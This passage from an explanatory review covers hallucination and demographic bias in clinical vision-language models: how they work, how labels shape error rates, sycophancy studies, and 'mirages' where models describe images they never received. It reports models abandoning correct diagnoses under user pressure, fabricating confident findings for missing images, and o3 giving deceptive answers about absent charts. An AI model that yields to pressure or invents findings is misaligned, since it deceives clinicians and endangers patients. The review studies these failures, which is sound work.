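# Hallucination and demographic bias in clinical vision-language models

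## How a clinical vision-language model works and what counts as an error

A clinical vision-language model is a program trained on both medical images and text. It takes an image, usually with a question or a note on why the patient came in, and returns a diagnosis, a written report or a recommendation. Developers have built these models for skin photographs, retinal images, tissue slides and CT scans, but much of the research on their mistakes concerns the chest X-ray, the most common imaging exam in the world.

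Clinical vision-language models sometimes describe findings that are not in the image, and their errors and advice can differ between patient groups. Judging either problem requires knowing how a model gets from pixels to an answer and where researchers get the answer they compare it with. Suppose a 70-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a chest radiograph shows fluid around the left lung, a pleural effusion. A model can handle that image in two main ways.

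### Matching the image to a phrase

*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXzero, a model made of two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. One encoder takes the radiograph, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and the other takes a piece of text. During training the model processed 377,110 radiographs with their reports, in batches of 64. Each step pushed the numbers for an image closer to those for its own report and further from those for the other reports in the batch. Nobody marked which images showed an effusion, but the model learned to link the word to the finding because radiologists tend to write "effusion" about images that show one.

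To check the 70-year-old's radiograph, the user supplies two phrases, "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". The model computes a similarity score for each, s₁ and s₀, and converts the pair into a probability:

p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₀))

With scores of 2 and 1, p comes to 0.73. To turn p into a diagnosis, someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. Tiu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each condition using a small set of images that radiologists had labelled, so the method still needs some labels. They also point out that the model cannot be expected to detect a condition that the training reports never mention, and that it may do poorly when the reports and the user describe a condition in different words.

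BiomedCLIP works the same way, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained it on a broader set of 15 million figures and captions from scientific articles. The figures include radiographs, microscopy, pathology and statistical charts. The only error a matching model like this can make is to give a wrong score to a phrase that somebody chose to test, because it cannot write sentences.

### Writing text from the image

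The other design attaches an image encoder to a language model. The encoder often comes from a matching model. LLaVA-Med, an early medical assistant, uses the one from BiomedCLIP. MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, is a well-documented example of this design. It follows the architecture of Google's general model Gemma 3, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for how Gemma 3 processes an image. Software resizes the radiograph to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch, and averaging the lists of neighbouring patches reduces them to 256 "visual tokens", each representing a square of 56 × 56 pixels. A final step converts the visual tokens to the same format as the language model's word tokens, and they go into the prompt alongside the user's text.

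The language model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the visual tokens, the prompt and the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "There is a small left pleural", the token "effusion" will get a high probability almost regardless of the image. This influence of text patterns alone is called the *language prior*. Depending on its settings, the model either always picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same radiograph can yield two different reports.

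Medical training can change either the encoder or the language model. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes tuning the encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, all but about 635,000 of which used patches of tissue slides, and then adapting the language model to it. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next version, for which Google left the encoder unchanged and trained only the language model further. The language model has no access to detail that the encoder drops. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) warns that small objects can disappear at the encoder's fixed input size and suggests cropping the image into several pieces. On a chest radiograph, the small object might be a nodule.

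Other specialist models combine different parts in the same order. MAIRA-2, for example, joins a radiology image encoder to the language model Vicuna (*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, 2025). General models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude also take an image with a prompt and return text, but their developers publish much less about how the models produce it. All of these models can mention any finding, including ones nobody asked about, which makes them useful for drafting reports but also lets them invent things.

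### Where the text and the labels come from

CheXzero and MedGemma both learned from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs and reports from one Boston hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe it in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. They identified everyone who had a chest radiograph in the hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then gathered all of those patients' chest radiographs from that period. The collection contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 people. A study is one examination, often with a frontal and a side view, and has one report. Radiologists dictated the reports during ordinary work. They had a summary of the patient's condition and could compare the new image with earlier ones. A model given only the new image therefore learns from reports whose writers had information that the image doesn't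 show.

Free text is awkward to score, so researchers convert reports into labels. The usual tool comes from Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, who built it for 224,316 radiographs from Stanford Hospital; researchers have since run it on MIMIC-CXR too. It covers 14 categories, among them pleural effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), fracture and "No Finding", and works in three steps on the report's closing summary, the Impression:

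1. It searches for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled.
2. It applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" comes out as uncertain, where a cruder rule would read "exclude" as a denial.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive; failing that, an uncertain one makes it uncertain, and otherwise a negative one makes it negative. A category without any mention stays blank.

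In one example, the report rules out effusion, describes a diffuse lung pattern that "can be seen with an atypical infection", and lists old rib fractures. The software labels effusion negative, pneumonia uncertain and fracture positive. It leaves edema, or fluid in the lung tissue, blank because the report does not mention it.

The software reads reports fairly well. Compared with two radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports, it reached an F1 score of 0.97 for spotting mentions, 0.95 for negations and 0.85 for uncertainty. (F1 combines the share of true items found with the share of claimed items that are true; 1 is perfect.) The larger problem is that people use a blank label as information about the image, when it only describes the report.

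Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how often labels taken from reports disagree with labels taken from images. For 500 Stanford studies, they compared the majority vote of five radiologists who looked only at the images with the labels of a radiologist who read only the Impressions, with blanks counted as negative. The image readers found cardiomegaly in 151 studies, but the report-based label was negative in 101 of them. One reason is that radiologists reading successive films from intensive care often do not mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. Another is that some reports mentioned the enlarged heart in the body but not in the Impression. For edema, the report-based label was positive and the image readers' label negative in 49 studies, partly because the reporting radiologist had earlier films and wrote phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema"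 about traces that nobody would identify from the single image.

Any published rate of fabricated findings depends on the *reference label*, the answer the study treats as correct. A model that correctly reports an enlarged heart can be marked down for inventing one if the label omits it. The effect of labelling on scores may be very large. MedGemma 1.5 4B (April 2026) has an average F1 of 89.5 out of 100 for five conditions on MIMIC-CXR images whose labels radiologists had reviewed, with blank and uncertain cases left out. Its average for the same conditions is 41.5 on another MIMIC-CXR test set, where labels came from the radiology reports and blank and uncertain both counted as negative. Gemini 3 Pro has a similar drop, from 85.0 to 39.4. The two test sets contain different cases, so the whole gap can't be attributed to labelling, but labelling very likely explains a large part of it.

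Comparing a model's text with a radiologist's full report doesn't rely on the labels, but the score still depends on the radiologist's writing habits. One radiologist may list every normal structure, while another writes "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) condensed the normal findings in the reference reports while keeping the clinical meaning, and rescored nine report-writing models. On one common metric, the first-ranked model fell to second and the third-ranked model rose to first.

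### Kinds of error

Suppose now that careful readers agree on everything the 70-year-old's radiograph shows: a small left effusion, a mildly enlarged heart, a nodule in the right upper lobe and a healed rib fracture. A model drafts this (invented) report:

*Small left pleural effusion. The heart is severely enlarged. There is a nodule in the left upper lobe. Small right pneumothorax. The effusion confirms pneumonia.*

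| In the image | In the draft | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | Small right pneumothorax | Fabricated finding |
| Healed rib fracture | Nothing | Omission |
| Nodule on the right | Nodule on the left | Wrong location |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Severely enlarged heart | Wrong severity |
| Effusion, cause unknown | Effusion "confirms" pneumonia | Faulty inference |

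The first sentence of the draft is correct. The last starts from a real finding but draws a conclusion the finding can't support, since effusions have many causes.

The number of errors a study counts depends on its rules. The misplaced nodule could count as one location error, or as two errors, a fabricated nodule on the left and a missed one on the right. Scoring with CheXpert-style labels would miss both the misplaced nodule and the "severely" enlarged heart, because the labels record whether a finding such as a lung lesion is present, but not its side or severity. A model can therefore score well on these labels even if its reports could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung.

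The meaning of *hallucination* also varies. Narrowly, it means output that the image does not support, which covers the pneumothorax but not the omitted fracture. Some authors also count omissions. *Can We Trust AI Doctors?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into consistency failures, which correspond to misdiagnoses, and completeness failures, which correspond to missed diagnoses but also include irrelevant remarks. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into anatomical, pathological and measurement errors, and puts missed disease in the pathological group. A hallucination rate under either scheme is not comparable with one that counts only fabricated findings.

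### Counting errors

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 patients, half are from group A and half from group B, and 100 of the 1,000 have an effusion.

| Patients | With effusion | Of these, called positive | Without effusion | Of these, called positive | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 45 | 450 | 60 | 90% | 13% |
| Group B | 50 | 35 | 450 | 30 | 70% | 7% |
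| All | 100 | 80 | 900 | 90 | 80% | 10% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the finding whom the model labels positive, here 80 of 100. The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without the finding whom it labels positive, here 90 of 900. Even with a 10% false positive rate, 90 of the model's 170 positive labels are wrong, because patients without an effusion far outnumber those with one.

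Both figures depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the model catches more effusions but also raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this by measuring only how the scores rank patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two patients with an effusion score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the patient with the effusion scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers can calculate an AUROC for matching models because these produce scores. A written report normally either mentions a finding or doesn't, so researchers use sensitivity and the false positive rate instead.

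### Two meanings of demographic bias

The model misses 10% of the effusions in group A and 30% of those in group B, a difference that the overall row of the table does not show. Unequal error rates among real patients are one meaning of demographic bias. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, tested CheXzero for it by sex, age and race, focusing on *underdiagnosis*, where the model calls a patient who has a disease healthy. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of cases missed for a disease label, and the false positive rate for the label "No Finding", where a false positive is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. Comparing sensitivity alone would miss that group B in the table also has fewer false alarms, which suggests that the model needs stronger evidence to call a patient in that group positive.

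The other meaning concerns advice. In a *counterfactual audit*, researchers keep the image and the case description fixed, change only the patient's stated group, for example from "a white man" to "a Black man", and compare the outputs. The audit doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. The *flip rate* is how often the answer changes. Some models give different answers to identical input, so researchers need to compare the flip rate with the *instability floor*, which is how often the answer changes when the same case is run twice. If changing the stated race alters 7% of recommendations and rerunning the same case alters 5%, most of the flips are due to instability rather than race.

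A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. CheXzero's usual prompt doesn't state the patient's race, so there is nothing to swap, but its error rates can still differ by race. A chatbot might read images equally well for everyone but recommend a follow-up scan less often when the prompt describes the patient as uninsured or Black.

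## Why models report findings that are not in the image

The draft report for the 70-year-old described a pneumothorax that the radiograph did not show. MedHEval, a benchmark for medical vision-language models, sorts hallucinations into three causes, any of which could explain this error. The model may have misread the image, for instance by taking a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. It may have lacked the medical knowledge to tell the two apart. Or it may have misused the context by reporting last year's pneumothorax, which the notes mentioned, as present.

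Those categories describe individual wrong answers. The reasons models make these errors so easily have more to do with how developers train them and what users type.

### Training on likely words

Training penalizes a report-writing model by −log p for each word, where p is the probability the model gave to the word the radiologist wrote. The total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows, given the information available to the model. These probabilities follow the image when it clearly shows whether a finding is present, but when the finding is faint or the encoder has dropped the detail, they reflect how common the finding is in the training reports.

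Suppose a hazy patch fits two diseases equally well, but disease A appears in 20% of the training reports and disease B in only 1%. A perfectly trained model sensibly gives A 20 times the probability of B, or about 95% to 5%. But if the software always picks the most probable word, the model writes A for every such patch. The one patient in 21 who has B then gets a report that includes a fabricated finding of A and omits B. Picking words at random according to their probabilities would sometimes produce B, but mostly in the reports of patients who have A.

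A model that relies on how often findings occur can also miss disease. Most chest films show no pneumothorax, so a model relying on frequency alone would usually report none, even when one is present. A model is more likely to fabricate a finding when the text it has already written implies one, as "There is a small left pleural" does.

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination and overconfidence to this training objective, but their experiments compare finished models and do not vary the training. A direct test would train the same model twice, making a finding rarer in one set of reports, and count how often each version reports it when it is absent from the image. The closest experiment to this concerns a phrase rather than a disease.

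### Comparisons with films the model never saw

Radiologists can consult earlier films, so their reports often contain sentences like "Cardiac size is unchanged". A model trained with only the new image cannot learn when those sentences are true, but it learns that they are common. It then writes them about patients whose earlier films it has not received, or who have none. In a report on a 70-year-old, an invented "unchanged right upper lobe nodule" could be more dangerous than many other inventions, because doctors may treat stability over time as a reason not to investigate.

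Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, traced invented comparisons with earlier exams to the training reports and tried two ways of removing such comparisons from them. The language model GPT-3, given a few examples, rewrote reports without the comparisons, while a smaller model called BioBERT marked individual words for deletion. Ramesh then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that builds reports by retrieving existing text, on the cleaned version of MIMIC-CXR. The retrained system averaged 0.2351 on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, and beat earlier systems by about 0.026. Since BERTScore compares whole texts, that gain doesn't measure how many invented comparisons disappeared.

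Later work also edited the reports but changed how the model learns from the edits. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used GPT-4 to label how much each line of MIMIC-CXR reports depended on an earlier examination. GPT-4 rewrote the lines that were partly dependent, and the researchers removed those that were wholly dependent, which sometimes left a findings or impression section empty. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other, so the model learns to favour the edited report over the original.

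Removing comparisons from the training text makes reports safer for patients who have only one film, but less useful when there are several to compare. Giving the model the earlier film instead lets a reader check whether "unchanged" is correct.

### Text in the prompt

The design of a text-generating model does not give visual tokens priority over the words of the prompt when the two disagree. Using the text is often right, since a referral note that mentions fever and a cough makes pneumonia more likely. It becomes a problem when the model uses the text to answer a question that it should answer from the image. In the extreme case, models describe an image when none was supplied.

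*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly text influences models' reading of PET/CT scans of cancer patients. (PET shows where an injected radioactive tracer collects, and CT shows the anatomy.) Each model received a scan and a statement about it and judged whether the two agreed. In some runs, the researchers added a rationale, a plausible explanation written by either a language model or a clinician. The table gives the share of false statements that each model rejected.

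| Model | No rationale | Rationale by a language model | Rationale by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

Clinicians' rationales lowered the share for all five models, though barely for the last. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that clinicians' prose is more persuasive because it resembles the reports the models trained on. They did not test that explanation, and Med-Flamingo's share fell much further with the language model's text.

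The first column also overstates how well the models did. Only half of the statements that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected when given no rationale were false, and no model did much better under any condition. Across the benchmark, at least half of the statements at every step are false, so rejecting statements at random would be right about as often. If this test used a similar mix, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of the false statements mainly because it rejected nearly everything. The clinicians' text then made it accept more statements, both true and false. The experiment shows that text changes the models' answers, but not that it overrides a correct reading of the scan, because there is little sign that the models had one.

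### Giving way to the user

A user's opinion is also text in the prompt. Models often drop a correct answer when the user disagrees, a tendency called sycophancy. If the user suggests a finding that isn't in the image, a model that agrees is reporting a fabricated finding.

Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, put 1,151 questions about radiology and pathology images, drawn from three datasets, to six openly available models. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it in three separate conversations. One challenge said that a senior radiologist disagreed, another that a panel of five radiologists had unanimously reached a different conclusion, and the last that current professional guidelines pointed elsewhere. Each named a specific wrong answer. These are the results for the 451 questions from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions:

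| Model | Type | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Correct answers kept under pressure | Average confidence beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | General | 0.309 | 0% | 0.914 |
| MedGemma | Medical | 0.492 | 2.7% | 0.943 |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 0.626 | 13.9% | 0.786 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.663 | 5.0% | 0.602 |
| IDEFICS2 | General | 0.711 | 30.3% | 0.833 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General | 0.944 | 0.6% | 0.755 |

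On all three datasets, Qwen3-VL had the best hallucination score but gave up every correct answer under pressure. MedGemma had the second-best score and gave up nearly all of its correct answers. IDEFICS2 resisted pressure best on VQA-RAD but had a poor hallucination score. Aranya and Desai conclude that avoiding hallucination trades off against resisting pressure, and suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it both more accurate and more compliant. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't fit this pattern because it did badly on both measures.

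The trade-off is less secure than the table makes it look, partly because of what the hallucination score measures. To compute it, Aranya and Desai blurred each image slightly and then heavily, and recorded the raw scores that the model gave to every possible next token, ℓ₁ for the slight blur and ℓ₂ for the heavy one. They then calculated

H(softmax(1.5 ℓ₁ − 0.5 ℓ₂))

Softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities, and H is their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Subtracting part of ℓ₂ reduces the influence of what the model would have written without the detail. Low entropy means that the model assigns most of the probability to a few tokens when the image has more weight. Those tokens can still be wrong, so a model that assigns very high probability to a pneumothorax that is not in the image would also score well.

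The study's sycophancy score also depends on confidence, because it weights each case in which a model gives in by the model's confidence beforehand. Qwen3-VL, MedGemma and LLaVA-1.5 all gave in at least 97% of the time on VQA-RAD, but LLaVA-1.5 has a lower sycophancy score (0.751, against 0.915 and 0.918) because it was less confident. Confident models will therefore tend to score well on one measure and badly on the other, regardless of their behavior. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the two scores is −0.53 (p = 0.023). Those combinations include only six models, and when each model's scores are averaged, the correlation is −0.49 and not statistically significant.

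The counts are more convincing than the correlation. Even the most resistant model changed about 70% of its correct answers on VQA-RAD after a single challenge. The type of challenge also mattered, as LLaVA-Med kept 22% of its answers when challenged by a senior radiologist but only 4% when challenged by a panel of five. The protocol did not include a neutral request to look again, which would have helped to separate deference to authority from a general tendency to change answers.

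All six models are small. Aranya and Desai report that they have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists only 4-billion and 27-billion versions. Larger models may be less likely to change their answers under pressure.

### Errors that carry forward

Reading a scan involves a series of judgements, and an early mistake can make the later ones wrong. A model that mistakes normal tracer uptake for a lesion may then report a size, location and diagnosis that are consistent with each other but unsupported by the scan.

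Med-StepBench divides the reading of a scan into four steps: identifying the part of the body, deciding whether there is a lesion, describing its features and reaching a diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues built it from 12,500 PET/CT studies at a Vietnamese hospital. It has 1,011,847 image-statement pairs, although 981,250 of them belong to the first and easiest step. The researchers made the false statements by altering true ones at the relevant step, for example by changing a lesion's size or substituting another disease. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an F1 of 0.98 on the first step in English and 0.73, 0.69 and 0.71 on the next three.

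Part of that drop comes from the falling share of false statements, which is about 71% at the first step, two-thirds at the second and half at the last two. A model that called every statement false would score 0.83, 0.80, 0.67 and 0.67 at the four steps, so GPT-4o shows clear skill at the first step and not much after it.

The scores also can't show whether errors carry forward, because Nguyen and colleagues graded each step separately. They came closer to testing this when they gave the model the correct statement from the previous step, which should have helped a lot if early errors were the main problem. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's F1 on diagnosis from 0.63 to 0.72, but it barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's diagnosis score and lowered its lesion detection score from 0.72 to 0.58.

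Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested carry-over directly in *ClinHallu*. They had 11 models answer 7,031 questions from four existing datasets in three stages: describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and reason from both to an answer. They then replaced the model's output at one stage with a reference version and let the model continue from there.

In one test question, a teenage boy has hurt his hip at a track meet, and the model must use an X-ray to identify the muscle that caused the injury. The X-ray shows a fragment of bone pulled away from the front of the pelvis, where the rectus femoris, a thigh muscle, attaches. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a fracture of the femoral neck, near the top of the thigh bone, and named the gluteus medius, a muscle of the buttock. The researchers then gave it a correct account of which muscle attaches where, but did not correct its description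 of the image. The model kept the wrong fracture, fitted the new facts to it, and again answered gluteus medius. When the researchers also corrected the description, it answered rectus femoris.

Across all 11 models, a corrected description raised accuracy by 12.7 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The gain from corrected knowledge varied far more, from 4.6 points on VQA-RAD, where many questions are about what is visible, to 33.4 on MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions like the one about the hip. The most important of MedHEval's causes therefore depends heavily on the questions used in a study.

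These gains are probably too high. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the reference stages, and Yang and colleagues kept only those that supported the correct answer, so the descriptions may give the answer away. On MedXpertQA, corrected descriptions also turned 22% of the originally right answers into wrong ones. The grading looks more reliable. A model also did the grading, but on a 10% sample, its verdicts on the image descriptions agreed with those of two evaluators with medical backgrounds about 92% of the time.

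Most models rarely made errors in the final stage when given a correct image description and correct knowledge. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the 11, did so in 2.3% of cases, while 25.8% of its own image descriptions contained something false. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. This is probably because the tasks were in text, so the models had no image to misread.

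A model can describe an image incorrectly and still answer a question about it correctly. On VQA-RAD, 47.8% of Qwen3-VL-32B's descriptions contained something false, yet it answered 78.6% of the questions correctly. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so at least 26% of the questions had both a false description and a correct answer. A benchmark that grades only answers would count all of those as successes. In a written report, a clinician could act on the false description.

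### Whether medical training helps

In the best-known evidence, general models hallucinated less often than models trained on medical material. Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones and found that the median general model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the median medical model (p = 0.012). Their test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one. Medical training should have helped if models invent findings because they misread images or lack knowledge.

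The seven tasks come from Med-HALT, a text-only benchmark. Three test reasoning, such as judging whether a suggested answer is right or recognizing that a question is nonsensical. The other four test memory for the medical literature, such as producing an article's web address from its abstract. A model can do very poorly on these memory tasks and still read radiographs well.

Besides medical training, the two groups also differed in age, size and reasoning ability, which could explain the whole gap. The general models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview, both trained to reason at length before answering. The medical models included PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, all adapted from the much older and weaker LLaMA family. MedGemma was newer, but still scored only between 28.6% and 61.9%, depending on the prompting method.

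Discussions of imaging have nevertheless cited the result. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) repeats both medians, argues that narrow clinical training gives models strong expectations that lead them to invent things, and reports a p-value below 0.001. With seven models against four, the rank test that Kim and colleagues used cannot produce a p-value below 0.006, even if every general model beats every medical one. The review's advice that buyers should ask for hallucination tests and not rely on a "medical" label is sound without the statistic.

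A fairer comparison is between the same model before and after medical training. ClinHallu reports results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for Lingshu-7B, which was developed from it. The table shows their averages over the four datasets, along with those of two newer general models.

| Model | False image description | False knowledge | Faulty reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 42.7% |
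| Lingshu-7B (same model, medical training) | 52.2% | 27.3% | 13.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (newer, general) | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (newer, general) | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 80.1% |

Medical training improved every column, but moving to a newer general model improved them all by more. A hospital that compares an older medical model with a current general one could easily conclude that medical training does harm, when the medical model started from a weaker base.

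Results on other tests are more mixed. On Med-StepBench in English, LLaVA-Med did slightly better than the general-purpose LLaVA-7B on the first three steps but much worse on diagnosis, with an F1 of 0.42 against 0.57.

Medical training can also make false image descriptions more or less common, depending on what the model is trained to produce. Yang and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-9B on some questions from PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, and tested it on others. Before this training, 34.7% of its image descriptions contained something false. Training on the answers alone lowered this to 32.8%, and training on all three stages plus the answer lowered it to 27.6%. Training on the knowledge stage without the image description raised it to 44.8%, even though the model answered more questions correctly than before.

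## Answers given when the image is missing

A model that relies on the words of a prompt can describe an image that nobody supplied. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) named this failure. In a *mirage*, the model receives only text but reports visual details with no sign of doubt. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination about an image that the model did receive.

The study is best known for showing how often models answer questions when the image is missing. It also argues that much of their success on medical image tests comes from the text of the questions, but that claim needs more careful interpretation.

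### Describing images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a test of 200 open-ended questions, with ten in each of 20 categories ranging from medical scans to licence plates and paintings. They sent each question as text only, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5 then checked each response for a statement that the model could not see an image or for any expression of uncertainty. A response with neither counted as a mirage.

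The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluations do, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The medical responses read like ordinary reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro described haemorrhages and fatty deposits near the centre of a retina, both signs of diabetic eye disease. When asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

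The 60% figure covers all 20 categories, and ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate for any one kind of medical image. It also comes from tests run through the programming interfaces that developers use. In the companies' chat apps, models more often responded that they had no image, but writing "Number of attachments: 1" in the prompt brought the mirages back.

Asadi and colleagues used a similar prompt to find out which diagnoses a model invents. They told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and photograph of a mole. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common outcomes, but the model named a disease more often than it gave those two answers combined. Frequent diagnoses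 included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

Part of this tendency to report disease may come from the prompt, since asking for a diagnosis implies that there is something to diagnose. When GPT-5 was asked whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it wrote a full report of a healthy chest. If the patient had a collapsed lung, that report would be more dangerous than a false alarm.

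### How a failed upload becomes a diagnosis

Suppose a patient photographs a mole and sends it through a clinic's app. The upload fails, but the app still sends the model the patient's question, with a note that one image is attached. The model writes "melanoma", and the app copies this into a diagnosis field. Neither the field nor the explanation beside it shows that the model had no photograph, so a nurse who opens the record sees what looks like a diagnosis based on the photograph.

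An image can also go missing when software fails to retrieve a scan from the patient's record, when one AI agent passes another only a summary of the case, or when a request exceeds a size limit. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of hospital cases, mainly because the interface accepted at most 100 images per request and many CT and MRI studies have more. That failure was safe because it was visible, but a program that dropped the images without warning and sent only the text would have hidden it. None of these studies measured how often images go missing in clinical use, so the number of patients at risk is unknown.

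A person would ask for the missing photograph. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the model's failure to do so to its training. Under the usual −log p penalty, the best possible model that ignores images has a higher average penalty than the best one that uses them, and they show that the difference is exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

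H is the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, or given both the question and the image V. In a hypothetical training set where 95% of the questions about pneumothorax had the answer "no", the question alone would leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The image could reduce that uncertainty by at most 0.29 bits per question, so training would do little to make the model use the image.

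Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing image, so nothing penalizes a model for answering one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect and ask about images that show something notable, which would explain why the answers lean towards disease.

OpenAI's results fit the point about missing examples. In the GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI describes removing images and other necessary content from some training tasks and rewarding the model for admitting it could not complete them. On a chart-reading test without the charts, the earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5 still produced mirages on Phantom-0.

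The improvement did not last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed them when it should have declined to answer. Clinical software often imposes such rules because it needs answers in a fixed format.

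### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They define the *mirage score* as

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

The four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) averaged 70–80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. The multiple-choice prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, so an answer was not necessarily a claim to have seen an image. These scores measure how well a model can perform using only the text.

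Because the mirage score counts lucky guesses, a score of 75% doesn't mean that three-quarters of a model's ability comes from text. If a hypothetical model scores 55% on yes/no questions without the image and 75% with it, its mirage score is 55/75, or 73%. But random guessing would score 50%, so the model is 5 points above chance without the image and 25 points above chance with it. Text therefore explains only a fifth of its performance above chance.

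The same problem affects one of the study's most striking claims, that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. The researchers used 430 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD. If the answers are evenly balanced, guessing earns 50% and images can add at most 50 points. The claim would therefore hold even for a model that got all its skill from the images.

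Subtracting the chance rate from the accuracies with and without images gives a fairer figure. The table gives this figure for the two medical benchmarks with five answer options, where chance is 20%. The accuracies without images come from counts that Asadi and colleagues report for a later step of their study.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image | Mirage score | Share of above-chance accuracy reached without image |
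|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
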